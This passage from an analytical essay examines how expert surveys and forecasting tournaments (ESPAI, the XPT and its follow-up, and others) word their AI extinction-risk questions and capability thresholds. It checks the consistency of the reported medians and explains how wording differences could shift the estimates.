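Unlike the general question, the HLMI question assumes that HLMI will exist, so it should get higher answers if such machines are the main danger. In 2023 the mean answer to the HLMI question was 9%, the lowest of the four and 7 points below the mean for the general question. The same people answered both kinds of question, so differences between groups can't explain the gap.

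The two means are not strictly contradictory. Treat the respondents as one person who gives HLMI a 90% chance of existing at some point and a 9% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does. For the overall risk to be 16.2%, the risk in the remaining 10% of cases has to be 81%:

$$0.9 \times 9\% + 0.1 \times 81\% = 16.2\%$$

That is less absurd than it looks, because those cases include the ones where weaker AI destroys humanity before anyone can build HLMI. Still, this person would have to believe that half of the extinction risk comes from such AI. Some researchers may believe this, but the view seems unlikely to be typical. Differences in the answer format and the outcome are more plausible explanations.

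In the HLMI question, anyone who wants to give 50% to the worst of the five outcomes has only 50% left for the other four. In the general question they enter a single number and don't have to consider what else might happen. This should mainly affect high answers, and the difference does lie there. Both questions have a median of 5%. But at least a quarter of respondents gave 19% or more in the general question, while only about one in ten gave 25% or more to "extremely bad" in the HLMI question. (A five-way split could also push answers up, if undecided people give each outcome about 20%, but that evidently didn't happen to most answers here.)

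The questions also describe different outcomes. "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" sounds broader than extinction or similar disempowerment, which should have raised the HLMI answers further. However, the next option in the HLMI question is "on balance bad", and its mean was 18%. If people lived comfortably but machines made all the important decisions, a respondent might count that future as "on balance bad" in the HLMI question and as permanent disempowerment in the extinction question. If futures like this account for 7 of those 18 points, the gap disappears. The HLMI question is also about overall impact, so respondents may weigh benefits against harms.

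The 2022 results complicate both explanations. The HLMI question had the same five options that year, but its mean was 14%, close to the general question's 15.7%. The gap grew from about 2 points in 2022 to about 7 in 2023, and the difference in wording can't explain that growth because it stayed the same. The HLMI mean was 9% in both 2016 and 2023, so 2022 may be the exception.

AI Impacts changed the order of some questions in 2023. According to its FAQ, half of the respondents answered a question about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. That might have led them to think of milder problems. If so, "on balance bad" should have gained most of what "extremely bad" lost, but its mean rose by only one point, while "more or less neutral" and "on balance good" each rose by three. Because AI Impacts chose that half at random, the 2023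 data could show whether the earlier question affected their answers.

The extinction question comes at the end of the survey, when respondents have spent longer thinking about AI, and this may raise their answers. Anyone can use the public dataset to learn more about the gap, by counting how many people gave extinction a higher probability than they had given "extremely bad" outcomes and checking whether most of them had given a large share to "on balance bad".

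### What the design cannot show

No two of the four questions differ only in capability level. The general and hundred-year questions describe the AI in the same words. The loss-of-control question changes both the AI described and the cause, and the HLMI question differs from the other three in nearly every element. The low HLMI mean shows that a high stated level isn't enough by itself to produce high answers, but with so many other differences, it doesn't show that naming a high level reassures people.

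Grace and colleagues report that the 2019 survey, which reworded the definition of HLMI, had a median of 2% for "extremely bad", compared with 5% in each round of ESPAI. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new definition, because the 2019 survey was separate from ESPAI and ran in a year when ESPAI didn't. The lower figure could just as easily reflect different respondents or different times.

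None of the questions is conditional on FAOL. The closest available evidence comes from the HLMI impact question, because respondents had been randomly assigned to first answer questions about the timing of either HLMI or FAOL. Grace and colleagues don't compare the two groups' impact answers in either their January 2024 preprint or the 2025 journal version.

The groups are large enough to make the comparison worthwhile, since the standard error of the difference would be about one percentage point even if their impact answers vary as much as the extinction answers do. A clear difference would show that the same definition of HLMI can lead respondents to imagine different machines. It wouldn't measure the risk from FAOL, because both groups were judging HLMI.

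A direct test would change only the phrase "future AI advances" in the general question, replacing it with HLMI for one random group and a less capable system for another. Each version would need the same instruction about whether to assume the system exists.

### The criticism in Scientific American

When the 2023 results came out, many headlines reduced them to a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers whom AI Impacts had invited. Some concerned the funding, which came partly from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Others concerned the choice of conferences, and two researchers criticised the wording.

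Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some of them told respondents to assume HLMI would exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought that almost any answer to such a question could support alarming conclusions. He is right that people can misquote a conditional estimate as an unconditional one. But the results don't suggest that the assumption inflated the estimates. The question that includes it has the lowest mean, and its median of 5% is the same as that of the general question, which doesn't.

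Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey's questions about extinction were speculative and gave no mechanism, and that it was unclear what the AI could do or when. The three extinction questions do leave the AI's capabilities unclear, but HLMI is defined. Only the hundred-year question sets a time limit, and no question combines a defined capability level with a date. The loss-of-control question names a general mechanism, though not the steps that would lead to extinction, and it received the highest estimates. Adding the kind of detail van Erven wanted might therefore raise the estimates he considers exaggerated.

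Dietterich also doubted that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and the survey doesn't ask them to justify their numbers. The loss-of-control question got higher estimates than the general question, which supports his doubt, because estimates based on careful analysis would not be higher for a narrower event.

Grace told Scientific American that it was important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She gave a fuller defence in AI Impacts' FAQ in 2025. She argues that all four questions had medians of 5% or 10%, so the finding that the typical researcher sees at least a 5% chance of something like extinction doesn't depend on how one question was worded. She also argues that if one group gives at least a 5% chance within 100 years, and another gives at least 5% to a more specific scenario, the chance over all time and from all causes must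 be at least 5%.

This reasoning assumes that answers to a narrow question set a minimum for answers to a broad one, and in this survey they don't. Applied to the loss-of-control question, it would put the 2023 median for the general question at 10% or more, but the actual median was 5%. Grace's conclusion still holds because the general question's own median reaches 5%.

Agreement between medians is also weak evidence that wording makes little difference. In the HLMI question, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% and 38% gave at least 10%, so about a fifth of all answers were at or just above 5%. A change of wording can therefore shift many answers without moving the median. This clustering also weakens the objection to Grace's results that unconcerned researchers dropped out. In her worst case, where the least worried people left or skipped the question, the true medians would be the 47.5th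 and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers, which are both still 5%. The means are more sensitive to wording, ranging from 9% to 19.4%. The survey therefore supports the claim that most respondents gave at least 5% however AI Impacts worded the question, but not the claim that wording makes little difference to the estimates.

Grace lists the uncertainty about outcomes among the survey's main limitations. She and her colleagues suggested in their paper that most "extremely bad" answers referred to extinction or similar disempowerment, because the medians were so close. In the FAQ she is more cautious, saying she doesn't know how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, since AI researchers often seem more concerned about other things. "Extinction" and "permanent and severe human disempowerment" may also bring different causes to mind.

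The level of AI that respondents have in mind can depend on how they interpret the outcome. Of the people who rated everyday and extreme scenarios in 2023, 73% thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. A respondent who counts a permanent dictatorship as severe disempowerment may be thinking of surveillance software only somewhat better than what existed that year, while someone who imagines machines killing everyone on their own initiative would have to assume a far more capable system.

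## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: risk questions that state no capability level

The risk questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) describe the AI even more briefly than ESPAI's "future AI advances" does. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes the extinction question, which asked how likely it was that "artificial intelligence" would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. Another question asked about an AI catastrophe, defined as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years.

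The tournament defined the outcome and the date far more precisely than ESPAI did. Forecasters could hardly disagree about whether 4,000 survivors count as extinction, but ESPAI respondents could easily disagree about what counts as severe disempowerment. However, "artificial intelligence" covers everything from a spam filter to a superintelligence, and neither tournament question told forecasters to assume that any particular kind of AI would exist. The answers are therefore unconditional estimates, and each forecaster had to decide which AI systems to consider and when they might arrive.

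| Outcome | Group | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

These are medians. For 2100, the AI experts' figure is nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction.

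Forecasters can still infer something about the AI's capability from the outcome in the question. One engineered virus might kill a tenth of humanity, but reducing the population below 5,000 means reaching people on remote islands and in isolated forest tribes, which probably takes a much more capable system. The superforecasters' median for extinction is 1% of their median for catastrophe for 2030, 4% for 2050 and 18% for 2100, as one would expect if they thought AI would become more capable over the century. The experts' percentages also rise, from 6% to 22% and then 25%.

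The percentages for 2030 deserve little weight, because few people can tell 0.0001% (one in a million) from a probability ten times larger. Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, says in an interview that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

### The systems forecasters had in mind

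Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments. According to Hadshar, the two core disagreements were whether "sufficiently advanced" AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way to kill so many people. So the forecasters introduced capability levels themselves, but they didn't all introduce the same one.

One team argued for a low forecast because only artificial general intelligence (AGI), not the AI of 2022, could do this much damage. Another team counted narrow AI as a separate danger, for example in weapons, pathogen research, power grids or the food supply. A third worried that armed forces would use AI they didn't understand in their strategic planning and end up in a nuclear war. Other forecasters discussed a machine that converts all available matter into computing power, or one that cools the planet because its servers run better in the cold.

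The intelligence an AI would need ranges from below human level, for misreading a radar signal, to far above it, for re-engineering the Earth. The word "cause" adds to the uncertainty. If generals launch missiles because of a faulty program, a forecaster could count either the AI or the generals as the cause.

Taken literally, the question covers all of these cases, so a careful forecaster would add up the risk from each. A forecaster who considered only superintelligence would be answering a narrower question. The summaries show which systems came up, but not how much each contributed to anyone's probability.

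The tournament's reciprocal scoring measured how well people predicted other people's answers. The top fifth of each group on this measure gave median extinction forecasts for 2100 of 0.088% (16 superforecasters) and 0.24% (five AI experts). These medians are less than threefold apart, compared with eightfold for the full groups. The gap may be narrower for reasons other than these forecasters better understanding each other's reading of the question. Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have long discussed forecasts together. Karger and colleagues also found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. If everyone's guesses lean towards their own view, people with low forecasts will do best at predicting the answers of a mostly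 sceptical group, whatever AI system they have in mind.

### Asking Nick Bostrom

The tournament asked about AGI separately, in a question on whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Bostrom is a philosopher known for *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI more capable than people. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the median forecasts.

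| Group | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Experts in all fields | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Appointing a judge avoids a common problem with long-range questions, where a definition written in 2022 may seem irrelevant by 2050. A system might pass every listed test and still be obviously limited, or fail one for a trivial reason, and a sensible judge can allow for that. The drawback is that forecasters have to predict the judge as well as the technology. Someone who thinks Bostrom has a low standard for AGI should give an earlier date than someone who thinks he would require superhuman science, even if they agree about what AI will be able to do. Bostrom was born in 1973 and would turn 127 in 2100, so the high figures for that year make sense only as forecasts about AI.

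Months of discussion reduced the standard deviation of the superforecasters' answers to this question by 42%. The standard deviation among the five AI experts roughly tripled, but in a group that small, one person changing their mind could have caused the increase.

The AGI question put to the Institute's later LEAP panel also depends on people's judgment, but it gives them all the same definition to apply. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two stated criteria. According to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, panelists estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert forecast is that this will happen by 2050.

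The XPT also asked about "advanced AI", which it defined with four tests:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges actively try to expose the machine
- answer questions well across many fields
- solve interview-level programming problems
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play.

The superforecasters' median date for a single system that meets all four was 2060, and the AI experts' was 2046. The superforecasters expected advanced AI well before they expected Bostrom to announce that AGI exists. They gave him a 20.5% chance of doing so by 2050, and *When Might AI Outsmart Us?* (Henshall, 2024) puts their 50% date at 2070. The risk questions refer to neither milestone.

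### The follow-up survey

After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, the Institute asked participants to complete a survey that included the conditional questions missing from the tournament. In some, respondents had to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070, meaning that cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labor or that AI had caused a comparably profound transformation. In others, they had to assume transformative AI (TAI) by 2070, meaning that global real GDP in some year had exceeded 115% of the highest earlier annual figure.

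| Probability of extinction | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% (21 people) |
| By 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% (23) |
| By 2100, assuming TAI by 2070 | 1% | 3% (23) |
| By 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% (23) |
| By 2200, assuming TAI by 2070 | 3% | 5% (23) |

The first row includes only the tournament forecasts of people who also took the survey. This restriction leaves out ten superforecasters, which lowers the superforecaster median from 0.38% to 0.225%, and eight AI experts, which lowers the AI expert median from 3% to 2%.

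When forecasters assume AGI, the superforecasters' median estimate for 2100 rises more than fourfold and the experts' rises threefold. When they assume TAI instead, the superforecasters' median rises by the same amount, but the experts' rises by only 50%. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters' estimates rise more than tenfold when the deadline moves to 2200. That increase reflects both the assumption and the extra hundred years, and the two effects can't be separated because nobody gave an unconditional estimate for 2200.

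If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity has at least 30 years with it before 2100 and at least 130 before 2200. The superforecasters' risk estimate is three times as high for the longer period, while the experts' rises from 6% to 7%. The superforecasters therefore seem to expect the danger to build up slowly, while the experts seem to expect it to mostly pass or kill everyone within a few decades.

The two sets of questions also cover different outcomes. Tournament forecasters estimated the probability of extinction caused by AI, with extinction defined to include a population below 5,000. Survey respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction", with no threshold or cause specified. A respondent who took that literally would have included nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids.

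The tournament had a separate question about extinction from any cause by 2100. The median answers were 1% for superforecasters and, as Karger reports in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, 6% for experts in all fields. The survey produced the same figures for extinction given AGI, so on a literal reading, the assumption of AGI added nothing to the total risk. The match is partly a coincidence, since the 6% for extinction from any cause comes from a broader group of experts. Many survey respondents probably did have AI in mind, because they had just been told to assume AGI, and Hadshar labels their answers as AI extinction risk. But some of the apparent fourfold increase may come from comparing a question about extinction from AI with one about extinction from any cause.

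### A coherence check

The unconditional and conditional figures together limit how likely AGI can be. By the total-probability identity, the overall risk includes the risk from worlds where AGI arrives by 2070, so it must be at least that large:

$$P(\text{extinction}) \geq P(\text{AGI by 2070}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{AGI by 2070})$$

Dividing both sides by the conditional risk gives a cap:

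$$P(\text{AGI by 2070}) \leq \frac{P(\text{extinction})}{P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{AGI by 2070})}$$

If the superforecasters' medians were one person's beliefs, that person could give AGI by 2070 a probability of at most 22.5% (0.225 / 1). The same calculation for the AI experts gives a maximum of about 33% (2 / 6). Either group would reach its maximum only if it assigned no risk to worlds without AGI by 2070.

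| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the chance of AGI by 2070 | 22.5% | 33% |
| AGI by 2070, from the follow-up survey | 13% | 20% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 21% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 75% | 87% |

The last two rows cover only people who also took the survey, and the figures are almost identical to those for everyone.

The survey's own AGI forecasts pass the check. For the superforecasters, the 13% of worlds with AGI by 2070 carry a 1% risk, so they contribute 0.13 percentage points of the 0.225 total. The other 0.095 points come from the remaining 87% of worlds, where the risk is about 0.11%. On these numbers, extinction is about nine times as likely with AGI by 2070 as without it. The same calculation for the experts gives a risk of 6% with AGI by 2070 and 1% without it.

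The Bostrom forecasts fail this test. The AI experts gave a 46% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. The chance by 2070 must be at least as high, but the cap is 33%. The superforecasters gave 21% for 2050, just under their cap. To stay under it in 2070, their forecast could rise by only one and a half points between 2050 and 2070, and would then have to rise by more than fifty points in the next thirty years. Henshall's date for a 50% chance is 2070, and 50% is far above the cap. A person who accepted that date and thought AGI carried a 1% risk would have to put the overall risk at 0.5% or more, over twice the actual median.

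The simplest explanation is that the two AGI questions refer to different capability levels. AI that is cheap and can fully replace human labor may be a much more demanding standard than AI that Bostrom would call general. If so, the forecasters weren't inconsistent, and anyone who combines their dates from the Bostrom question with their conditional risk estimates is mixing two milestones. However, the respondents also differed. About 30 superforecasters and five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, while 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts answered the survey.

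The check itself can mislead, because medians don't obey the inequality even when every person does. Here are three invented forecasters who see no risk without AGI:

| Forecaster | Chance of AGI | Risk given AGI | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Emil | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Fay | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Median | 50% | 1% | 0.2% |

Each row is consistent, but the medians imply that the chance of AGI is at most 0.2 / 1 = 20%, while the median chance of AGI is 50%. This mismatch happens when people who consider AGI unlikely also consider it dangerous, or the other way round. The reliable method is to apply the inequality to each respondent separately and count how many violate it. The Institute could do this, because the same people gave all three numbers.

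The difference in outcomes could remove the caps on the probability of AGI. If the survey's respondents estimated extinction from any cause, their figure should be compared with the tournament's all-cause estimate. For the superforecasters, both figures are 1%, which allows any probability of AGI up to 100%.

Survey respondents also answered once, alone and with no reward for accuracy, whereas tournament participants had months of discussion and could win prizes. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month after the last tournament forecasts and early in the survey period, so some respondents may have become more worried by the time they answered the survey. That would raise the conditional figures and make the caps too low.

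Rounding also affects the cap, because people who think a risk is around 1% tend to write 1%. If the superforecasters' 1% stands for a value between 0.5% and 1.5%, their cap could be from 45% (at 0.5%) to 15% (at 1.5%).

### AGI and TAI

The survey is one of the few in which the same people estimated the risk at two stated capability levels. The superforecasters gave TAI a 3.8% chance of arriving by 2070 and AGI a 13% chance, but they estimated the same risk for both. The AI experts gave TAI 15% and AGI 20%, and they thought a world with TAI was half as dangerous by 2100 as one with AGI.

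The AGI definition is mostly about what machines can do and at what price, while the TAI definition is about the economy and doesn't mention AI. The comparison with the highest earlier year rules out an ordinary recovery from a recession, so AI is the obvious way to get such growth, but respondents have to make that link themselves. A year of 15% growth also suggests that factories, trade and statistical offices are still working, which respondents could reasonably take as a sign that the arrival of powerful AI had gone fairly well. That might explain the experts' lower figure.

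There is good evidence that some respondents didn't apply the TAI definition. The survey asked about the same growth threshold again without calling it transformative AI, this time with a deadline of 2100. Hadshar gives these medians:

| Group | TAI by 2070 | Growth above 15% in some year by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (78) | 3.8% | 3% |
| Experts in all fields (58) | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts (23) | 15% | 5% |

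The event is the same and the second deadline is thirty years later, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. It is lower in all three groups, and only a third as high among the AI experts. Unlike the coherence check, this comparison works for medians, because if everyone in a group gives the later date at least as high a probability as the earlier one, the group's median for the later date must be at least as high too. If the same people answered both questions, which seems likely because the numbers match, some of them must have contradicted themselves.

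Hadshar points out the contradiction in the superforecasters' answers, where it is smallest. The most likely cause is that people responded to the name "transformative AI", which sounds plausible for 2070, and paid less attention to the growth figure, which sounds extreme. If the superforecasters did the same in the risk questions, they were estimating the risk from very powerful AI both times, which would explain why their answers for AGI and TAI were identical.

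A similar mismatch appeared with AGI. About 38% of superforecasters agreed that it would arise within the next 50 years, but only 26% gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070. Among experts in all fields, the shares were 61% and 36%. The two extra years in the 50-year statement can hardly explain these gaps. Agreeing with a statement may require less confidence than giving a probability of at least 50%, or the definition next to the numerical question may have been stricter about what counts as AGI.

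The difference between the experts' 6% for AGI and 3% for TAI is harder to interpret. If every world with TAI also has AGI, the experts' own figures imply that 15 of every 20 worlds with AGI also have TAI. If the risk is 3% in those 15 worlds, it must be 15% in the other five to average 6% across all 20. AGI without an economic boom would then be five times as dangerous as AGI with one. Someone could defend that view, for instance by arguing that an AI that seizes power early might prevent the boom, but the typical expert probably did not work through this implication.

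With 23 people, the median is the twelfth-highest answer, and a few different answers could move it from 6% to 3%. If the 23 were a random sample of AI experts, a 95% confidence interval for the true median would run from about the seventh-lowest answer to the seventh-highest. The AI researchers in the 2024 round of ESPAI had quartiles of 1% and 25%. If the XPT experts' answers were spread as widely, the interval would cover much of that range, and both of their medians would fall well inside it. Random sampling is also a generous assumption, since they volunteered for a long tournament and then for a follow-up survey.

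The growth question suggests how unstable the medians of such small groups are. In the tournament, five AI experts who later took the survey gave a median probability of 25% to growth above 15% by 2100. When 23 AI experts answered the same question in the survey a few months later, their median was 5%. In the Rodriguez and Harris interview, Karger cites a 25% figure for AI experts, compared with 2% to 3% for superforecasters, as one of the strongest disagreements between the two groups.

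## How demanding the threshold is: from most paid work to every task

Most surveys that state a capability level define it by how much human work AI can do. The amount ranges from about half of all paid tasks to every task. If risk estimates depend on the stated level, they should differ across that range.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013 about HLMI. Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) gives their definition of HLMI as a computer that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human. This is much weaker than the definition ESPAI later used. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee questioned 164 people at three AI conferences in 2018 about AI that could do increasingly large shares of paid tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress*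 (2022), by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, describes the 2019 survey that reworded ESPAI's definition. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on existential risk asked 59 attendees, mostly leaders in AI safety, about AGI, which they defined as AI that can fully automate over 90% of roles in the 2025 economy.

The table runs roughly from the weakest threshold to the strongest.

| What AI can do | Standard | Survey and year | 50% chance by |
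|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of paid tasks | "a typical human" | Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 2028 |
| "most human professions" | "a typical human" | Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2040–2050 |
| 90% of paid tasks | "a typical human" | Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 2043 |
| ">90% of all tasks" that are economically relevant | "the median human paid to do that task" | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2060 |
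| ">90%" of roles | Human workers, and more cheaply | AI safety leaders, 2026 | 2033 |
| 99% of paid tasks | "a typical human" | Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 2068 |
| "every task" | Human workers, and more cheaply | ESPAI, 2023 | 2047 |

The order is only rough because the definitions differ in whom the AI must match, as well as in the share of tasks it must do. Read literally, matching a typical human at surgery is easy because a typical human can't operate, but it is hard to match the median person paid to do it.

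A share of roles is also a higher bar than the same share of tasks, because AI fully automates a role only when it can do every task in it. Suppose every role consists of 20 tasks and AI can do 90% of all tasks. If the tasks it can't do all belong to the same tenth of roles, it can fully automate the other 90%. If they are scattered at random, it can fully automate only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of roles. If every role contains two of them, it can't fully automate any. One of the safety leaders thought that more than a tenth of roles need a human-like body, in which case software alone could never fully automate 90% of roles.

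Few of these thresholds come with a usable risk figure. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked nothing about catastrophe. Müller and Bostrom asked about risks, but 72 of their 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, and Walsh notes that this group was the most eager to respond. The safety leaders estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment before 2100 without being told to assume AGI, so their median of 25% is not conditional on reaching the stated threshold. That leaves the medians for "extremely bad" outcomes, which were 2% in the 2019 survey and 5% in ESPAI.

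### Thresholds seen alone and in a series

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked every respondent about several thresholds, and the higher ones drew much later dates. The median time until a 50% chance of reaching the threshold was 10 years for half of all paid tasks, 25 years for 90% and 50 years for 99%, so going from 90% to 99% added as many years as it took to reach 90%. Fifteen people gave dates for the 99% threshold that were so remote the researchers counted them as "never", compared with six for 90%.

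Forecast dates hardly differed between groups that read different thresholds. In 2016, ESPAI respondents who read the every-task definition put a 50% chance of HLMI 42 years away, by the calculation method that Zhang and colleagues prefer. In 2019, new respondents who read the over-90% definition put it 41 years away. A general shift towards later dates could have hidden some of the wording's effect. When 49 people from the 2016 survey were recontacted and read the every-task definition again, their date moved from 2062 to 2076, but in such a small group the change could easily be chance.

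People may pay attention to a percentage mainly when they can compare it with another. If so, a risk question with only one threshold might get much the same answer whatever the percentage. The series could also exaggerate the differences, since respondents who see the thresholds rise from 50% to 99% may infer that their answers should rise too.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also distinguished between reaching a threshold with many specialised systems that together cover the tasks and with one broad system that can do them all. At the 90% threshold, the median forecast was 25 years for specialised systems and 32.5 for a broad one. At 99%, it was 50 years for both. The 2019 definition allows specialised systems because it includes the word "collectively". The distinction could matter more for risk than for dates, because one system with all the skills might be able to plan, while a thousand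 programs that each do one job may be unable to plan anything together.

### Why the 2019 median was lower

Zhang and colleagues asked ESPAI's question about the long-run impact of HLMI, with the same five options and the same instruction to assume that HLMI will exist. Their 2% may not mean that researchers see less danger in AI that does 90% of tasks than in AI that does all of them.

But the 373 people who answered didn't all read the same definition. Most were new respondents, who read the over-90% definition; the team had invited all 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. The others, recontacted from the 2016 survey, read the every-task definition. Of these, 68 answered the impact question in both years, so roughly 300 of the 373 had read the weaker definition. The published median of 2% combines both groups' answers.

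The team checked whether the definition made a difference before pooling the answers. It scored each respondent from −2, for certainty of an extremely bad outcome, to +2, for certainty of an extremely good one. Those who read the every-task definition were less optimistic, scoring 0.15 lower on average, but chance could explain the difference (standard error 0.10, p = 0.14).

This check is not sensitive enough to detect a gap between 2% and 5%. Moving three percentage points from "more or less neutral" to "extremely bad" lowers a respondent's score by only 0.06, and moving them from "extremely good" lowers it by 0.12, but a difference needed to be about 0.2 to be statistically significant. The team also did not assign the definitions at random. Everyone who read the every-task version had already taken part in 2016.

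The two surveys differ in other ways. The new definition drops the requirement that machines be cheaper than people, and it limits the tasks to those in O\*NET, a database of what current occupations involve. The 2019 questionnaire also covered immigration and the ethics and governance of AI, so respondents may have been thinking about those topics when they answered the impact question. The surveys were three years apart, but the average score of the 68 people who answered both was almost identical in both years, which is some evidence against a general change of mood. However, the margin of error on that comparison is about ±0.18, twice the difference between the two full surveys.

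The difference between the means may be too small to need explaining. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9% in 2016 and 7% in 2019. ESPAI's mean fell by five points between 2022 and 2023 under a single definition, so a two-point gap is well within the ordinary variation between rounds. The team could have measured the threshold's effect directly by giving each definition to a random half of the new respondents.

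### Whether a higher threshold should raise the estimate

A stronger threshold could raise or lower the risk estimate. A machine that can do every task could do more harm than one that can do most of them. But AI will probably reach the stronger threshold later, which leaves more years for safety research and regulation. Assuming that HLMI exists also implies that humanity survived long enough to build it. And the question asks about the overall impact "of this", meaning HLMI, so a respondent can reasonably leave out damage done by earlier systems.

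A little algebra shows why these considerations don't settle the direction. Suppose AI has reached a weaker threshold *W*, and consider a stronger threshold *S*. With probability *q*, a catastrophe happens before AI reaches *S*. With probability *s*, AI stalls short of *S* and no catastrophe ever follows. Otherwise AI reaches *S*, and the risk from then on is *r*. Then

$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid W) = q + (1 - q - s)\,r \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{catastrophe} \mid S) = r$$

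The stronger threshold carries the higher risk only if

$$r > \frac{q}{q+s}$$

Here are three sets of invented beliefs:

| Catastrophe before *S* (*q*) | Harmless stall (*s*) | Risk given *S* (*r*) | Risk given *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 5% | 6.4% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 2% | 10% | 25% | 24% |

All three views are reasonable. The stronger threshold has the lower risk in the first row and the higher risk in the other two. More capable machines raise *r* and more time to prepare lowers it, but which threshold has the higher risk also depends on *q* and *s*, and the surveys provide almost no information about either.

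In all three rows the two risks are close together. A question about the long run covers everything that follows the threshold, so the risk given *W* already includes most of the danger from *S*. This makes it harder to attribute the 2019 result to the definition. To consistently give 5% at every task and only 2% at over 90%, a person would have to put the chance of a harmless stall at 60% or more. Few researchers seem to expect that. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey, only nine more people answered "never" for 99% of tasks than for 90%. So either the gap between 2% and 5% has another cause, or many respondents considered only the risk from the machine in the definition and ignored its successors.

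ESPAI has included separate questions about those successors. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions two years after HLMI, and a 60% chance after thirty years, up from 50% in 2016. For a dramatic speed-up in global technological progress, the medians were 20% after two years and 80% after thirty. Another question described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

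The typical respondent therefore gives a 40% chance that, thirty years after HLMI, no machine is vastly better than people at everything. Someone who shared that view and attributed the whole 5% risk from HLMI to such machines arriving within those thirty years would put the risk, given their arrival, at 5% / 0.6 = 8.3%. A survey that used the higher threshold could therefore get an answer of 8.3% instead of 5% from the same person with the same beliefs.

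### Dangerous systems below the threshold

A reader commenting on AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 survey objected that AI could kill everyone before anybody observes high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labor. For that reason, the reader argued that forecasts of either are weak evidence of how close a lethal system is.

HLMI arrives only when machines can do the last remaining task, whereas a catastrophe may require only some of them. An AI that shuts down power grids doesn't need to know how to fold laundry. If $t_i$ is the date when AI can do task *i* as well as people, and *D* is a set of tasks that would be enough to cause a catastrophe, then

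$$\max_{i \in D} t_i \;\leq\; \max_{\text{all } i} t_i$$

The left side is the date of the first system that can do everything in *D*, and the right side is the date of HLMI, leaving cost aside. The first system that can do everything in *D* could come decades before HLMI. In that case, the HLMI date is falsely reassuring, and a risk estimate that assumes HLMI is built leaves out the catastrophes that would prevent that.

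The inequality depends on human-level skill being enough to overpower humanity. If it takes machines far better than people at strategy or weapons design, the first dangerous system could come after HLMI, and ESPAI's respondents think such machines might take decades more. The HLMI date is therefore too late or too early as a warning, depending on what a catastrophe requires.

Defenders of ESPAI can reply that its questions about "future AI advances" have no threshold. A respondent who fears an engineered virus in 2030 can include that risk when answering the general question, but not easily when answering the one about HLMI. The general question had the higher mean in 2023, which fits the objection, although the two questions differ in more than capability level.

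The reply addresses the risk estimate but not the date. ESPAI has no question about when AI will first be able to cause a catastrophe, and the hundred-year version of the extinction question only places the risk within those hundred years. A reader who wants to know how soon that could happen has only the dates for HLMI, full automation, and particular jobs and tasks.

### Uneven capability in 2026

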